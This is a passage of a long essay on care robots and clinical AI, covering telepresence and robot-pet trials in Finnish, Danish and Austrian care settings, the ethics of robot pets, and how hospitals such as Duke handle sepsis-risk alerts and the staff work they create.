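The trial ended in December 2023 with "encouraging results", according to the City of Helsinki's *Välkky robot’s practical training at Laakso Hospital comes to end*. Twelve nurses had learned to operate the robot. It worked for a few hours at a time, mostly with about five patients, handing out items, taking temperatures and making conversation. The city acknowledged the connection problems, but the head nurse said the nurses had found the work meaningful and the patients had been curious and willing to talk. One patient thought Välkky could help with loneliness.

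Forum Virium Helsinki, the city's innovation company, helped to coordinate the trial. Its article *The world’s most advanced care robot received a promising welcome* reports praise from both nurses and patients. An entry on the trial by OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public-sector innovation, reports this praise in exactly the same sentence, so it adds no independent support.

The city and the researchers may both have been right about what they saw, because the interviews took place in August and the trial ran for four more months, during which the engineers improved the controls and the nurses came to need less help. But the two accounts conflict on touch. Forum Virium Helsinki describes an electronic skin that lets nurse and patient feel each other's touch. A nurse told the researchers that this had been a big attraction at the launch but that "in real life we were not able to use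 that function". Touchlab's director makes the more modest claim that the skin made contact safe, which could be true even if the operator felt nothing, because the robot's arms sensed force and moved away when a patient pushed them.

Patients' own views are the weakest part of the evidence. Six patients agreed to an interview, but five dropped out because their condition worsened, they went home early or they needed a procedure. The remaining patient, a man in his eighties, said he would find it repulsive if Välkky fed him. On reflection, he added that it would make a difference if a nurse were operating the robot, because he could talk to her during the meal. Nettleton and colleagues take this as a sign that a robot could bring human feeling even to intimate care.

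But he was only imagining the meal, because Välkky never fed him. One interview cannot show how many patients would agree with him, or whether patients noticed the distraction the nurses described. The interview also leaves out patients who became too ill to talk, who may have needed comfort most. Still, his condition for accepting the robot was sensible, and there is a little more evidence for it from the ward. Patients were comfortable with Välkky when a nurse in uniform walked beside it. One patient asked, "Where is the nurse?" when a roboticist in ordinary clothes walked beside it instead.

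Touchlab's director was surprised that greater autonomy was among the features people most wanted. More autonomy could free the operator from driving the robot, so that she could give the patient more attention. It could also replace her, leaving the man with nobody to talk to while he ate.

### Doctors on night rounds

Without Välkky, patients on the Helsinki ward would have had a nurse in the room, but in intensive care at night the alternative to a robot may be a phone call. Veeva's *The role of off shift robotic telerounding between physicians and nurses*, a trial record, describes the routine in one surgical unit. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, was there from about 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. After that, the doctor on call phoned at least once a night to discuss the patients with a resident, a doctor still in training. The trial compared these calls with rounds by telepresence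 robot, which let the senior doctor also see the patients.

Beane and Orlikowski (2015), in *What Difference Does a Robot Make?*, studied night rounds in a post-surgical intensive care unit, where staff struggled to coordinate because they assessed the same very sick patients differently. They found that rounds by robot intensified the results, making coordination better in some cases and worse in others, depending on how far from the bedside the staff had prepared.

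Suppose a resident doctor prepares for a round from the records, without examining the patient. If the round is by telephone, she reads out the figures and the senior doctor accepts them. If it is through the robot, he sees that the patient looks worse than he would expect from the figures, and the round turns into an argument about what she missed. This may help the patient, but it can leave the nurse without a clear plan for the night. If the resident has just examined the patient, she can use the robot's view to point to what she found, and they can settle a disagreement in a minute. Either way, the senior doctor can question more through the robot, which makes the resident more accountable.

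Patients and families liked seeing a doctor through a robot. In *Robotic telepresence* (2011), a survey in a surgical intensive care unit, 92% of respondents wanted the unit to keep using its robot. Their approval is good evidence that they felt looked after, but it doesn't show much about how well the doctors and nurses worked together afterwards, because most of that happens out of patients' sight.

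### Edith's son comes to visit

In January 2015 a nursing home on the outskirts of Aarhus, Denmark, received Beam, a telepresence robot that looks like a screen on legs and wheels. The municipality hoped that more contact with relatives would make residents less lonely. *Here comes my son!*, by Svendsen and Jespersen, follows one call that November between Edith, a resident with dementia, and her son Hans.

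The call took a lot of work. Gitte, who taught staff and residents to use the home's technology, phoned Hans beforehand to confirm the arrangement. A technician had replaced a part the week before, after trouble with a software update. Hans then appeared on the screen and steered Beam down the corridor with his arrow keys until the connection faltered and it stopped. On bad days the picture blurred, and he could find his way only because he knew the building from visiting in person. Someone had to open a double door for him and then hold Edith's front door open with a button, since she couldn't remember how it worked. If he met no staff on the way, he had to phone the home for help, and a care worker might have to interrupt her work with another resident.

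All this work became invisible to Edith. She first ordered the robot out of her room, but let it in once she heard her son's voice. When the researcher spoke of Hans calling her through Beam, she objected that he didn't call but "just comes."

This may be the best result one could expect from a telepresence robot, but Hans was an unusually willing user. Gitte said few relatives shared his interest, and another relative had needed long training. The conversation was short and a little awkward with a researcher on the sofa. Svendsen and Jespersen did not measure whether the calls made Edith less lonely or how much staff time they took in total. Their study shows what kinds of work a call can involve, and a manager who counted only the minutes of conversation would miss most of that work.

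One of those tasks, protecting residents' privacy, was more than technical. Beam connects as soon as a relative calls, without anyone in the home answering. When Hans reached his mother's open door, a care assistant standing in the doorway told him she was in the bathroom, and he waited. A resident who cannot work her own front door would find it hard to keep a robot out, so staff who let visitors in this way also have to protect her privacy.

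### The woman with the dog

More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought Paro, the robot seal that Ito loved at Sakura, in the late 2000s. Most of these seals are now reportedly unused. *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them at Frydendal, a home for about 60 people with dementia. One broke in a washing machine after a resident spilled cocoa on it. The other sat in a locked office and would not switch on. In 2021 the municipality sent simpler robot cats and dogs, which purr, bark or meow and make small movements when someone touches them. A Danish distributor sold the dog for about $360, compared with about $7,070 for Paro.

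Simone Felding began five months of fieldwork there in September 2021. Municipal workers had told her that the home was using the robots successfully, but she found the robots in residents' closets, in the attic and in the locked office. After seven weeks she began carrying them around herself. Her findings therefore describe residents with a robot and an attentive anthropologist who had plenty of time. Staff had little time because of the pandemic and a shortage of workers. When Felding told two of them that the robots did not work without a person, they were visibly disappointed and said that doing without employees "was kind of the whole point".

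Residents could see a robot as an animal one moment and a machine the next. Petra propped the robot dog up and asked whether it had fallen asleep, then said there must be something stiff inside "that doll". Hanne said she couldn't hold the robot cat because she was allergic. When Felding explained that it was mechanical and had batteries, Hanne laughed and said, "Don't try to fool me!" She agreed to try it, then shouted that it itched, and Felding quickly took it away.

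Some encounters with the robot cat went better. *Playfulness and disruptions* (Felding, Teupen and colleagues, 2025), a second article on the same fieldwork, describes how a resident named Erik brushed the cat, asked it if it was naughty and gasped theatrically when it meowed. Felding had not heard him put words together in sentences like that before. Another resident found the noise annoying and wanted the cat to shut up. Soon afterwards Erik had a fit of sneezing, looked exhausted and told the cat to get lost. The study involved 11 residents, 13 staff and three relatives in one home, so it cannot show how often a robot pet cheers someone up. But Erik's case shows that a person's response can change within minutes, which matters if staff plan to hand out a robot and leave.

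### Stella on the dialysis unit

Carers may object to a robot pet even when the patient enjoys it and has no dementia. At a hospital in Austria, the psychologist of a dialysis unit persuaded a drug company to pay for a Paro robot seal and named it Stella after the sponsor. Ahlin and Mann (2025) describe a 75-year-old patient they call Frau Hermann in *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*. Every other day she spent about four hours attached to a machine that cleaned her blood. Her husband had Alzheimer's disease and lived in a nursing home, and she often saw nobody on the days between treatments. She loved animals, brushed Stella's fur and said she had fallen in love with the seal's eyes.

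The nurses argued over lunch about Stella, the robot seal. One thought it sad that patients now needed an animal on batteries to keep them satisfied. Others asked what the alternative was, and whether that mattered as long as the patient was happy. The seal also added to their work. Before a patient could use it, they had to take a swab for resistant bacteria and wait for the result, then disinfect the fur and lay an extra sheet on the bed. The head nurse told a doctor that she couldn't stand it. She later said she had an ethical problem with an artificial animal that imitates human feelings.

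Ahlin and Mann attribute the nurses' unease partly to their job. Nurses are supposed to offer a compassionate presence at the bedside, and Stella seemed to compete with them for that role. Stella didn't compete with the kidney doctors, who dealt with blood and medication, or with the psychologist, who saw patients for an hour at a time in her own office. This explains why Stella mattered more to nurses than to doctors, but not why the nurses disagreed with one another. Some seem to have put the patient's pleasure first, while others asked why a sick woman had so little company that she needed a robot.

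Frau Hermann soon gave up Stella, the robot seal. Other patients had been shaking their heads, and according to a note for the staff, she was embarrassed. Five years later, a doctor recalled that a new boyfriend had also scolded her, telling her she was no longer a baby. The doctor's dates are vague, so it is less certain that the boyfriend influenced her decision than that the other patients did. None of them was responsible for her care, but they influenced it more than the nurses who had tried to talk her out of using the seal.

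### Is a robot pet a deception?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets in 2002, and later wrote with Linda Sparrow about robots in aged care. Sharkey and Sharkey took up his objection in 2012, arguing in a passage that Ahlin and Mann quote that any benefit of a robot pet comes from deceiving an older person into thinking she could have a relationship with it.

The argument's factual claim is that people benefit from robot pets only because they mistake the robot for something that can return their affection. Its moral claim is that a carer who owes someone honesty should not help her in that way. If both are true, the carer cannot defend using the robot by pointing out that it makes a resident happy, because making her happy was the purpose of the deception.

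Frau Hermann's case is evidence against the factual claim. Ahlin and Mann report that she knew Stella was a device and still enjoyed it. She also said Stella recognised her, which a defender of the argument could take as a sign that she enjoyed more than stroking soft fur. But people say such things about cars and houseplants without being confused about what they are. Her case shows that not every benefit depends on a false belief, though it is weak evidence about people with advanced dementia, who were the main worry.

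Felding and colleagues defend robot pets as a form of play. They use a definition of playfulness that puts engagement ahead of realness, so Erik could play with the cat whatever he believed about it. They add that play let him lead the encounter, in a home where staff usually decided what happened and tried to keep everything calm. This is a good reason to value Erik's play, but it does not fully answer the charge of deception. Pretending is innocent when everyone knows it is pretence, and Felding often couldn't tell whether residents were pretending.

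Another defence of these robots is that they can comfort people. For a frightened person who will forget any explanation, relief from distress may matter more than an accurate belief about a toy. Felding and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned whole groups rather than individuals, where Paro helped to manage behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia. The effects varied greatly between people, and between occasions for the same person. A mistaken belief can also cause distress. The first time Erik saw the cat lean back, he seemed very startled, and a staff member had to explain that it had not died. The argument from comfort therefore supports offering a robot only while someone stays to watch.

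Felding's own conduct shows that what people say about a robot matters a great deal. The robot cat and dog were of the same simple kind, and she told Hanne truthfully that the cat was mechanical. But when Petra asked whether she took the dog outside in time to pee, Felding falsely said that she did. Felding and colleagues argue against fixed rules about what to call the robots, because staff need to adapt to what a resident sees in them at that moment. Correcting Petra could have been unkind. On another day, when a fellow resident asked Petra whether the dog needed new batteries, her pleasure seemed to vanish.

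A reasonable compromise would be to not interrupt a resident's game, but to tell her the truth if she sincerely asks what the robot is. Hanne asked this and got an honest answer. Petra's question is harder, since she was asking about the dog's needs and may not have wanted to know whether it was a dog. A carer who knew her well could judge what to say better than someone following a written policy, but that carer should be prepared to explain her answer to Petra's family.

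Being honest with patients about robot pets does not resolve the related complaint that giving them to adults treats those adults like children. Frau Hermann was embarrassed even though nobody had deceived her. In her case, though, the humiliation came from other people's scorn. Taking away the seal she enjoyed to protect her dignity would have ignored her own view of what was dignified.

### Which duties can pass through a machine?

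A person can be present to a patient through a robot if the patient can recognise and answer them. Edith accepted Beam because it connected her with her son. The manager of her home used it from the Philippines to talk to residents who already knew the manager. A doctor on call can use a robot to meet part of the duty to look at a patient before deciding on treatment, and the nurse in the room can object on the spot. Välkky's operators could hold a conversation and hand over a small object, though this demanded attention. An AI agent that phones patients has no such person on the line, so whoever uses it still has a duty to give patients somebody to talk to.

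Välkky did not convey comforting touch, at least by August 2023. Better sensors might let the nurse feel the contact in her hand, but she could still miss what else was happening in the room if the controls were taking up her attention. A robot cat that responds to a touch on its back cannot detect that the person touching it wants it gone, so someone nearby also has to notice when contact is unwelcome. Felding did this when she took the cat from Hanne, and so did the care assistant who asked nothing of Edith and told Hans where she was.

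Staff are still responsible for being honest with patients and explaining why the robot is there. On the dialysis unit, these duties were split. The psychologist chose Stella, then asked the head nurse to offer it to patients. The head nurse thought it was wrong, so she asked around "for the fun of it" and made a joke of the offer. A patient who wanted a serious explanation would have had to find the psychologist, who worked part-time in another part of the hospital.

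These duties take time, which a home that buys robots because it is short of staff may not have. When Felding asked the staff at Frydendal what to do with the cats and dogs at the end of a day, they usually told her to lock them in the office.

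## Who has to act on an AI warning about a patient?

A hospital computer can calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, but somebody has to notice the score, decide whether it matters and start treatment. Hospitals divide this work in different ways. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses phone doctors about the patients with the highest scores. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, bedside staff have to check every alert themselves. How a hospital divides the work determines who loses time to false alarms and who has to explain why nobody acted on a warning.

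### From risk score to treatment at Duke

Duke began using its warning system, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department in November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes each step. When a patient arrives, the software starts reading her electronic record, including test results, vital signs and medication. Every hour, a deep learning model that has learned patterns from a large set of past cases gives her a new risk score, an estimate of how likely she is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate check runs every five minutes to find patients who already meet the criteria.

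The results appear on an iPad that a rapid response nurse monitors. These nurses have experience with hospital patients who suddenly get worse. Patients who score above 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria appear in black. The nurse has instructions to phone the attending physician in the emergency department about every patient in either group.

The physician then decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. If not, the nurse moves the patient to a page for screened patients. If so, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment page, where Duke Health explains that timers start for three and six hours. These are the deadlines in SEP-1, a treatment protocol with dozens of steps. Since 2015 the US government has required hospitals to report how often they complete the protocol, and it publishes the results. The nurse follows each patient's treatment until it is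 finished. Most of the software's functions support this last stage, because Duke's clinicians believed that sepsis treatment usually failed through poor follow-up after somebody had spotted the problem.

The nurse sees the AI's output on the Sepsis Watch screen without seeing the patient, and talks by phone with a physician who can examine the patient but doesn't see the screen. They can compare the AI's output with the patient's condition only by talking to each other, so they rely heavily on that call.

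### Why Duke put a nurse in the middle

An earlier warning system at Duke sent pop-up messages straight to frontline staff. For some high-risk patients it fired more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the preparations for Sepsis Watch before its launch, describes the earlier system as a general one, meant to predict cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care and death. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of its alerts. The two percentages may cover different periods or kinds of alert, but in both cases staff dismissed most of the warnings.

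Duke's team hoped that a nurse's call would be harder to ignore than a pop-up and would spare doctors from watching another screen. But the nurse had little formal power to filter the warnings, because she had to call about every high-risk patient. A clear directive also barred her from diagnosing or treating sepsis on her own. Her job was to pass the warning to someone with the authority to act on it. In the Hart case, that person happened to be within earshot, but Duke required the conversation as part of its procedure.

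### Five calls for one true case

At the 60% threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, so a nurse who phoned about five patients in red would expect one to be a true case. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that in the six-month pilot about seven patients a day were at high risk and 14 met the criteria for sepsis. Nurses who called about the seven high-risk patients would expect one or two true cases (7 × 0.2 = 1.4). If no patient was in both groups, the nurses had about 21 calls to make a day, or one every 70 minutes.

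A score above 60% therefore did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and a doctor who took the number literally would have overestimated the risk at least threefold. The nurses made this mistake less likely by passing on the risk category instead of the number.

A hospital can increase the positive predictive value by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more patients. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis.

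| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 50 |
| True cases among them | 40 | 25 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases caught) | 80% | 50% |

The higher threshold gives staff 135 fewer false alarms but leaves 15 more patients without a warning. An emergency doctor told Elish that staff ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, "you're risking harm to a patient."

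Whether it is good enough for 20% of alerts to be correct depends on what happens after an alert. About one in ten Duke patients who develop sepsis die in hospital, so a doctor would probably put up with four unnecessary phone calls to learn about one patient with sepsis. Starting treatment for all five patients would be much harder to justify. Duke could accept a threshold with many false alarms because a physician still had to make a decision after each alert.

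### Defending a score nobody could explain

Elish continued her fieldwork after the launch, and over the whole project she did 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. An outside funder paid for her research. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the rapid response nurses, described the work to Tom Simonite for *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (WIRED, 2020). Some doctors reacted to the calls with indifference or suspicion. Many weren't used to taking direction from nurses, and in the first weeks some didn't know why a nurse was phoning. Sarro said that when they asked why the software had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

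The nurses responded by opening the patient's record before they phoned the doctor. The designers had not planned this step, which one interviewee called "due diligence". It let the nurse answer the doctor's questions with a full clinical picture. In Procter and colleagues' terms, she was preparing a situated account, fitted to a busy and possibly sceptical listener. The account explained why the patient might have sepsis, which is what the doctor needed to know, but not why the model had raised the score.

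This extra step is a weaker check than it seems. The nurse was mostly reviewing evidence the model had already used. She was also looking for reasons to support a warning she had to pass on anyway, and a sick patient's chart usually contains some. She could still find something the model had missed, such as another explanation for a fever, and the doctor could examine the patient. But when both agreed with the score, the three assessments were not independent.

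The nurses also learned when to call. They avoided certain times of day and found out whether a doctor was in the mood to hear about an algorithm's warning. In a talk for Data & Society, the New York research institute where Elish worked, Sarro and a Duke manager described how the job included knowing the team's schedules and asking how physicians were. This tact probably got more warnings heard, but it also exposed the nurses to blame. The procedure required them to call about high-risk patients immediately, so a nurse who waited for a better moment would have had to justify the delay if the patient got worse. Calling at once would have followed the rules but might have helped the patient less if it annoyed the doctor.

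Without an explanation for the scores, staff invented their own. One nurse thought the system searched records for keywords, which it did not. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. These misunderstandings concerned Mark Sendak, a data scientist who helped to lead the project, more than he had expected, and his team changed its training and documentation. Sendak and colleagues also concluded that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a separate interview study at Duke, found that clinicians' trust depended on how accurate and useful the model seemed in their own experience. Experience is a sensible guide for someone who takes 50 calls, but a doctor who takes only five could easily see no true case.

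In their report *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins argue that a new system breaks existing hierarchies and habits of communication, which someone has to repair before the system can work. According to the Data & Society summary, nurses did most of this repair work, while the people who build the model get the prestige of innovation. An essay on the same research, which McNealy shared with a mailing list on maintenance work in *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (2020), adds that repair "is not about recovering a status quo". The Duke nurses took on a new role, regularly phoning physicians about patients the nurses had never met, rather than restoring their old relationship with emergency doctors.

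Duke paid for part of this effort by creating a full-time post for someone to work with frontline staff and the departments involved. But that person could not make the nurses' calls for them.

### Accountability without an explanation

Sendak and colleagues defend using a model whose outputs could not be explained. Doctors often rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, because regulation makes the tests reliable. Experts disagree about who has sepsis, so there is no settled account of the disease for an explanation to match. A member of the team called the human body itself "a black box". Treatment is also largely standard whatever the cause.

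They argue that other arrangements made Sepsis Watch accountable. The hospital developed the model on its own patients and tested it silently for three months before staff used it. Frontline nurses and doctors helped to design it. A one-page sheet for staff, modelled on a drug label, stated the model's purpose and warned that it gave no reasons for its scores. Leaders from nursing, medicine and information technology met every month to review problems and change the procedure. The builders kept a 55-inch monitor in their office showing the live system, under the motto "You build it, you own it". They also registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

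Some of these arrangements are accountability in Bovens's sense. The monthly committee could question the builders and require changes, and it changed the procedure after the first month of feedback from nurses. But the innovation team had a seat on the committee, so it was not independent of the project. An outside board that monitored safety was closer to a separate forum, although one of its members was the chief nursing officer. Patients had no seat on either body, as far as Sendak and colleagues describe them. Their interests were represented through the hospital's ethics review and the ordinary duties of emergency staff.

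The comparison with laboratory tests is weaker. Sendak and colleagues describe the regulation of machine learning in healthcare as still at an early stage, which is why so much depended on Duke's own efforts. They also acknowledge that even if a model's output needs no explanation, a clinical decision does, and that connecting the two takes significant work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did much of that work. The committee and the monitor may have made the builders answerable for the system as a whole, but they did not help Sarro answer a doctor's questions about an individual patient.

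An explanation might not have solved her problem. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare lab at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that staff won't use a new "team member" they find unintelligible. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, TREWS, a sepsis system tested at five hospitals, lists its reasons for flagging a patient. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of its roughly 32,000 alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis, according to the American Medical Association (AMA). That is a far better response than Duke's old pop-ups got. But TREWS was also right more often than Sepsis Watch, so its accuracy, rather than the reasons it listed, may have won clinicians over.

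The people making this argument have ties to Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues built and evaluated it, and Duke paid for its development and licensed the model to a company called Cohere Med in July 2019. Elish had separate funding, but she co-wrote their paper. She and Sarro also co-wrote Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, with the developers. That paper openly reports problems the team had not foreseen, which counts in its favour. Still, nobody in this group was well placed to conclude that the hospital should have bought a different system or hired more nurses.

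### Did patients do better?

Duke's evidence of success is about the process of care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* says the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1 after the launch. According to the 2025 review, 62% of patients were already receiving antibiotics on time before the launch, and 90% had blood cultures taken. Neither share could double, so the claim must refer to the complete set of steps, which a hospital fails if it misses any one. The institute also says the model had the potential to save eight lives a month, but this was an estimate of what early warnings might achieve, and the report gives no measured change in deaths.

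*Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, Duke University's registry record of the trial, lists 32,003 participants between November 2018 and July 2019. Before the launch, Elish reported that the team had deliberately set a modest goal of managing sepsis better, not necessarily reducing mortality.

The evidence that better compliance saves lives is poor. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all observational, and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that following or introducing the protocol was associated with lower mortality. One difficulty is that patients with simpler illnesses are easier to treat according to the protocol and also more likely to survive. In a study described in CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, the apparent benefit of compliance disappeared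 after the researchers adjusted for the severity and complexity of patients' illnesses.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after they introduced COMPOSER, a model that sends its alerts to nurses. Hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, and compliance rose by five percentage points. The researchers adjusted for other changes, but the period after the launch lasted only 145 days, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

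*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* had a stronger design. Its researchers randomly chose about half of 1,377 patients at risk of missing the three-hour treatment deadline and paged their clinicians. Clinicians ordered the full treatment for 29.6% of these patients and 21.1% of the others. Mortality was almost identical, at 8.4% and 8.3%. But with so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. It also tested a reminder to finish treatment rather than a prediction of who would fall ill.

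Another hospital that bought the Duke model would get the score without the nurses who had learned to deliver it. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 patient visits at Summa Health, a community health system. A test like this can show whether the model still identifies the right patients at another hospital, but not what emergency doctors there will do when a nurse phones.

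### Should the alert go to the nurse, the doctor or both?

A doctor can follow the sepsis protocol only if she gets the warning in time, and the nurse often decides how it reaches her. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the required process. This approach fits what Elish saw at Duke, where a physician's response depended partly on how a nurse had prepared for the call. A hospital that measures only whether doctors complied would overlook the nurses' share of the result. The study's outcome is again compliance, so even a strong effect on it would not show that more patients survived.

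In *To Catch a Killer* (2021), the same three researchers had earlier designed a policy for sending alerts that allowed for how caregivers respond, and tested it on a large hospital system's past data. It detected 22% more sepsis cases than the hospital's existing alerts. Where both raised an alert, the new policy did so 39 hours earlier on average. The extra time is less useful if the patient still looks well. Duke's institute warned that an alert 72 hours ahead of any symptoms would only create confusion, and trained its own model to look no more than 12 hours ahead. A test on old records also can't show how staff would react to such an early warning.

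Columbia University's trial record *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* describes four randomly assigned groups, in which an alert went to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The alerts followed simple rules about signs such as temperature and heart rate. This design can separate the effect of who receives the alert from the quality of the prediction, which a study of one hospital's routine cannot do. But the trial measures time to treatment and would not capture an awkward phone call or a nurse's extra half-hour with the records.

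At Our Lady of the Lake Health in Louisiana, nurses are involved before the alarm instead of after it. *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives*, an article from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders, reports that the electronic record prompts nurses in the emergency department to enter whether a patient has an altered mental state or a suspected infection. Their answers help determine who counts as a possible sepsis case. The hospital reports 39% fewer sepsis deaths, which is a very large drop, but the figure comes from its own account and there is no comparison group. These nurses can at least look at the patient, which the nurse with the iPad at Duke could not do.

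### When staff must check every alert

Elven Mitchell, the Modesto nurse who thinks that about half of his hospital's monitoring alerts are false, also serves on its rapid response team. He told Scientific American that the compulsory checks pull nurses away from patients whom staff already know to be at high risk. He called it "a trying-to-make-it-work system". Kaiser Permanente replied that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the tools.

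If Mitchell's estimate is right, the alerts have a positive predictive value of about 50%, two and a half times that of a high-risk flag at Duke. His figure is one nurse's impression, and a false alert about general deterioration differs from a false alert about sepsis. Even so, the comparison suggests that the share of false alarms is a poor guide to how much they burden staff. When an alarm at Duke was false, a rapid response nurse had looked at the record and a doctor had spent time on a phone call. In Modesto, a nurse has to leave a patient's bedside to respond, and that patient loses the nurse's attention.

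Kaiser's reply also leaves out the decision Mitchell complains about, which is whether an alert is worth checking. Care teams may decide how to treat a patient after an alert, but under the policy he describes they must check every one. A nurse with an unstable patient in front of her might reasonably want to finish with that patient first. Doing so breaks the rule, and she will have to explain herself if the alert turns out to be real.

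There is still a good reason for the rule. When Duke let staff cancel pop-ups, they cancelled most of them, and some of those warnings may have been correct. If half of all alerts are correct (a positive predictive value of 50%), ignoring them would be reckless. The hospital could keep the rule and ease the burden by assigning someone without patients of her own to make the first check, or by letting a nurse hand an alert to a colleague. Either would require more staff on the shift, though a hospital may have hoped the monitoring would save it from adding any.

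### How Epic's sepsis model performed

Unlike Duke, most hospitals don't build their own warning system. Many adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. Scientific American reports that the model was substantially less accurate in later evaluations than Epic's marketing had suggested.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. The model probably picks up doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, the order enters the record, and the model raises the patient's score. The alert then appears to confirm the doctor's suspicion, although it is partly based on it. Including these later data in a test therefore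 overstates how well the model would do its intended job of warning staff who have not yet noticed a problem.

Researchers writing in Nature Medicine, quoted by Freethink, mention a sepsis alert in use at a great many hospitals that caught just 33% of cases, so it missed two in three. They don't name the system in that sentence, but the description fits Epic's. According to EHRIntelligence, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported trouble with the volume of alerts. COVID-19 can cause many of the same abnormal readings as sepsis, so the alerts may have become less informative just as nurses had the least time for them.

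Epic disputes this account. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company says that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common set of simple rules while catching more true cases. It adds that UCHealth in Colorado found 19% fewer alerts than with another standard score. Fewer alerts are welcome on a busy ward, but the older methods used for comparison produced a great many, and a hospital also needs to know which patients the model does not flag.

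In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, a physician who introduced the model at his own hospital offers a better defence. He argues that validation studies test a model in isolation, while patients benefit from the whole response to an alert. His hospital randomly assigned about 600 patients to one of two groups over five months. The Michigan Hospital Medicine Safety Consortium reports that, in what appears to be the same trial, patients received antibiotics sooner when the record displayed a sepsis flag and also notified a pharmacist, with no increase in undesirable or potentially harmful treatment.

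The trial and the Michigan result are compatible. A model that mostly flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis can still speed up treatment if it brings in a pharmacist who gets the antibiotics ready. Duke's clinicians had also blamed follow-up more than detection. But such a model offers little protection to a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, and staff who expect it to catch such cases may look less carefully themselves.

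Epic says a second version of the model performs better. Scientific American reports that claim without figures, and the earlier results cannot confirm or refute it. A hospital could check the claim by running the new version on its own past patients, using only what the record contained before anyone ordered a test or started treatment. If the scores do no better than chance on those data, the hospital's nurses will spend much of their time alerting doctors to patients the doctors already suspect have sepsis.

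## How do doctors justify a judgement that an AI has shaped?

Staff use a sepsis score mainly to decide which patient to look at. Software that reads scans goes further and marks where there may be a tumour or broken bone, which is close to the judgement the doctor has to make. Whether she accepts or dismisses the mark, a colleague can ask her why. Doctors had ways of answering that question before AI, and most of those ways depend on other people who can ask, object and reply.

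### How a radiologist explains a reading

In the British breast screening that Procter and colleagues observed, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decided whether to recall her for more tests. Much of their skill was in telling dangerous features from harmless ones. Tiny specks of calcium can be a sign of cancer. Benign specks are usually larger, coarser and rounder, but calcified arteries and dust or talcum powder on the film can look like the dangerous kind. A radiologist examines the size, shape, number and distribution of the specks, which Procter and colleagues call "undressing" the feature. By doing this, she reaches a decision and has reasons for it that another radiologist would recognise.

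The readers recorded their decisions on a paper form. The radiographer who took the images noted what the woman had said about her health, such as a pain that her GP thought was muscular. On one form the first radiologist wrote only "new", and the second thought the feature was related to hormone replacement therapy. An outsider would learn little from this, but a colleague would learn more because she knows what a competent reader checks before writing "new". The form also has to satisfy people outside the unit, since anyone who later questions the decision will start from it.

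Once doctors had found a cancer, a larger team discussed the treatment. At the meetings that Procter and colleagues attended, the clinician responsible for the patient gave a short history, then the radiologist showed the images and the pathologist reported on the tissue samples. The clinician proposed a treatment, sometimes after a long discussion, and wrote the decision on a form while nurses and administrators made their own notes. Anyone with relevant knowledge could speak, and surprising results led to debate.

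These teams already used a formula, the Nottingham Prognostic Index, which combines factors such as the size and grade of a tumour into a score. They could also view survival curves based on that score on a screen. A formula can therefore be part of a doctor's justification. It helps that a colleague who doubts the score can check the measurements behind it and ask the pathologist about them.

### A mark without a reason

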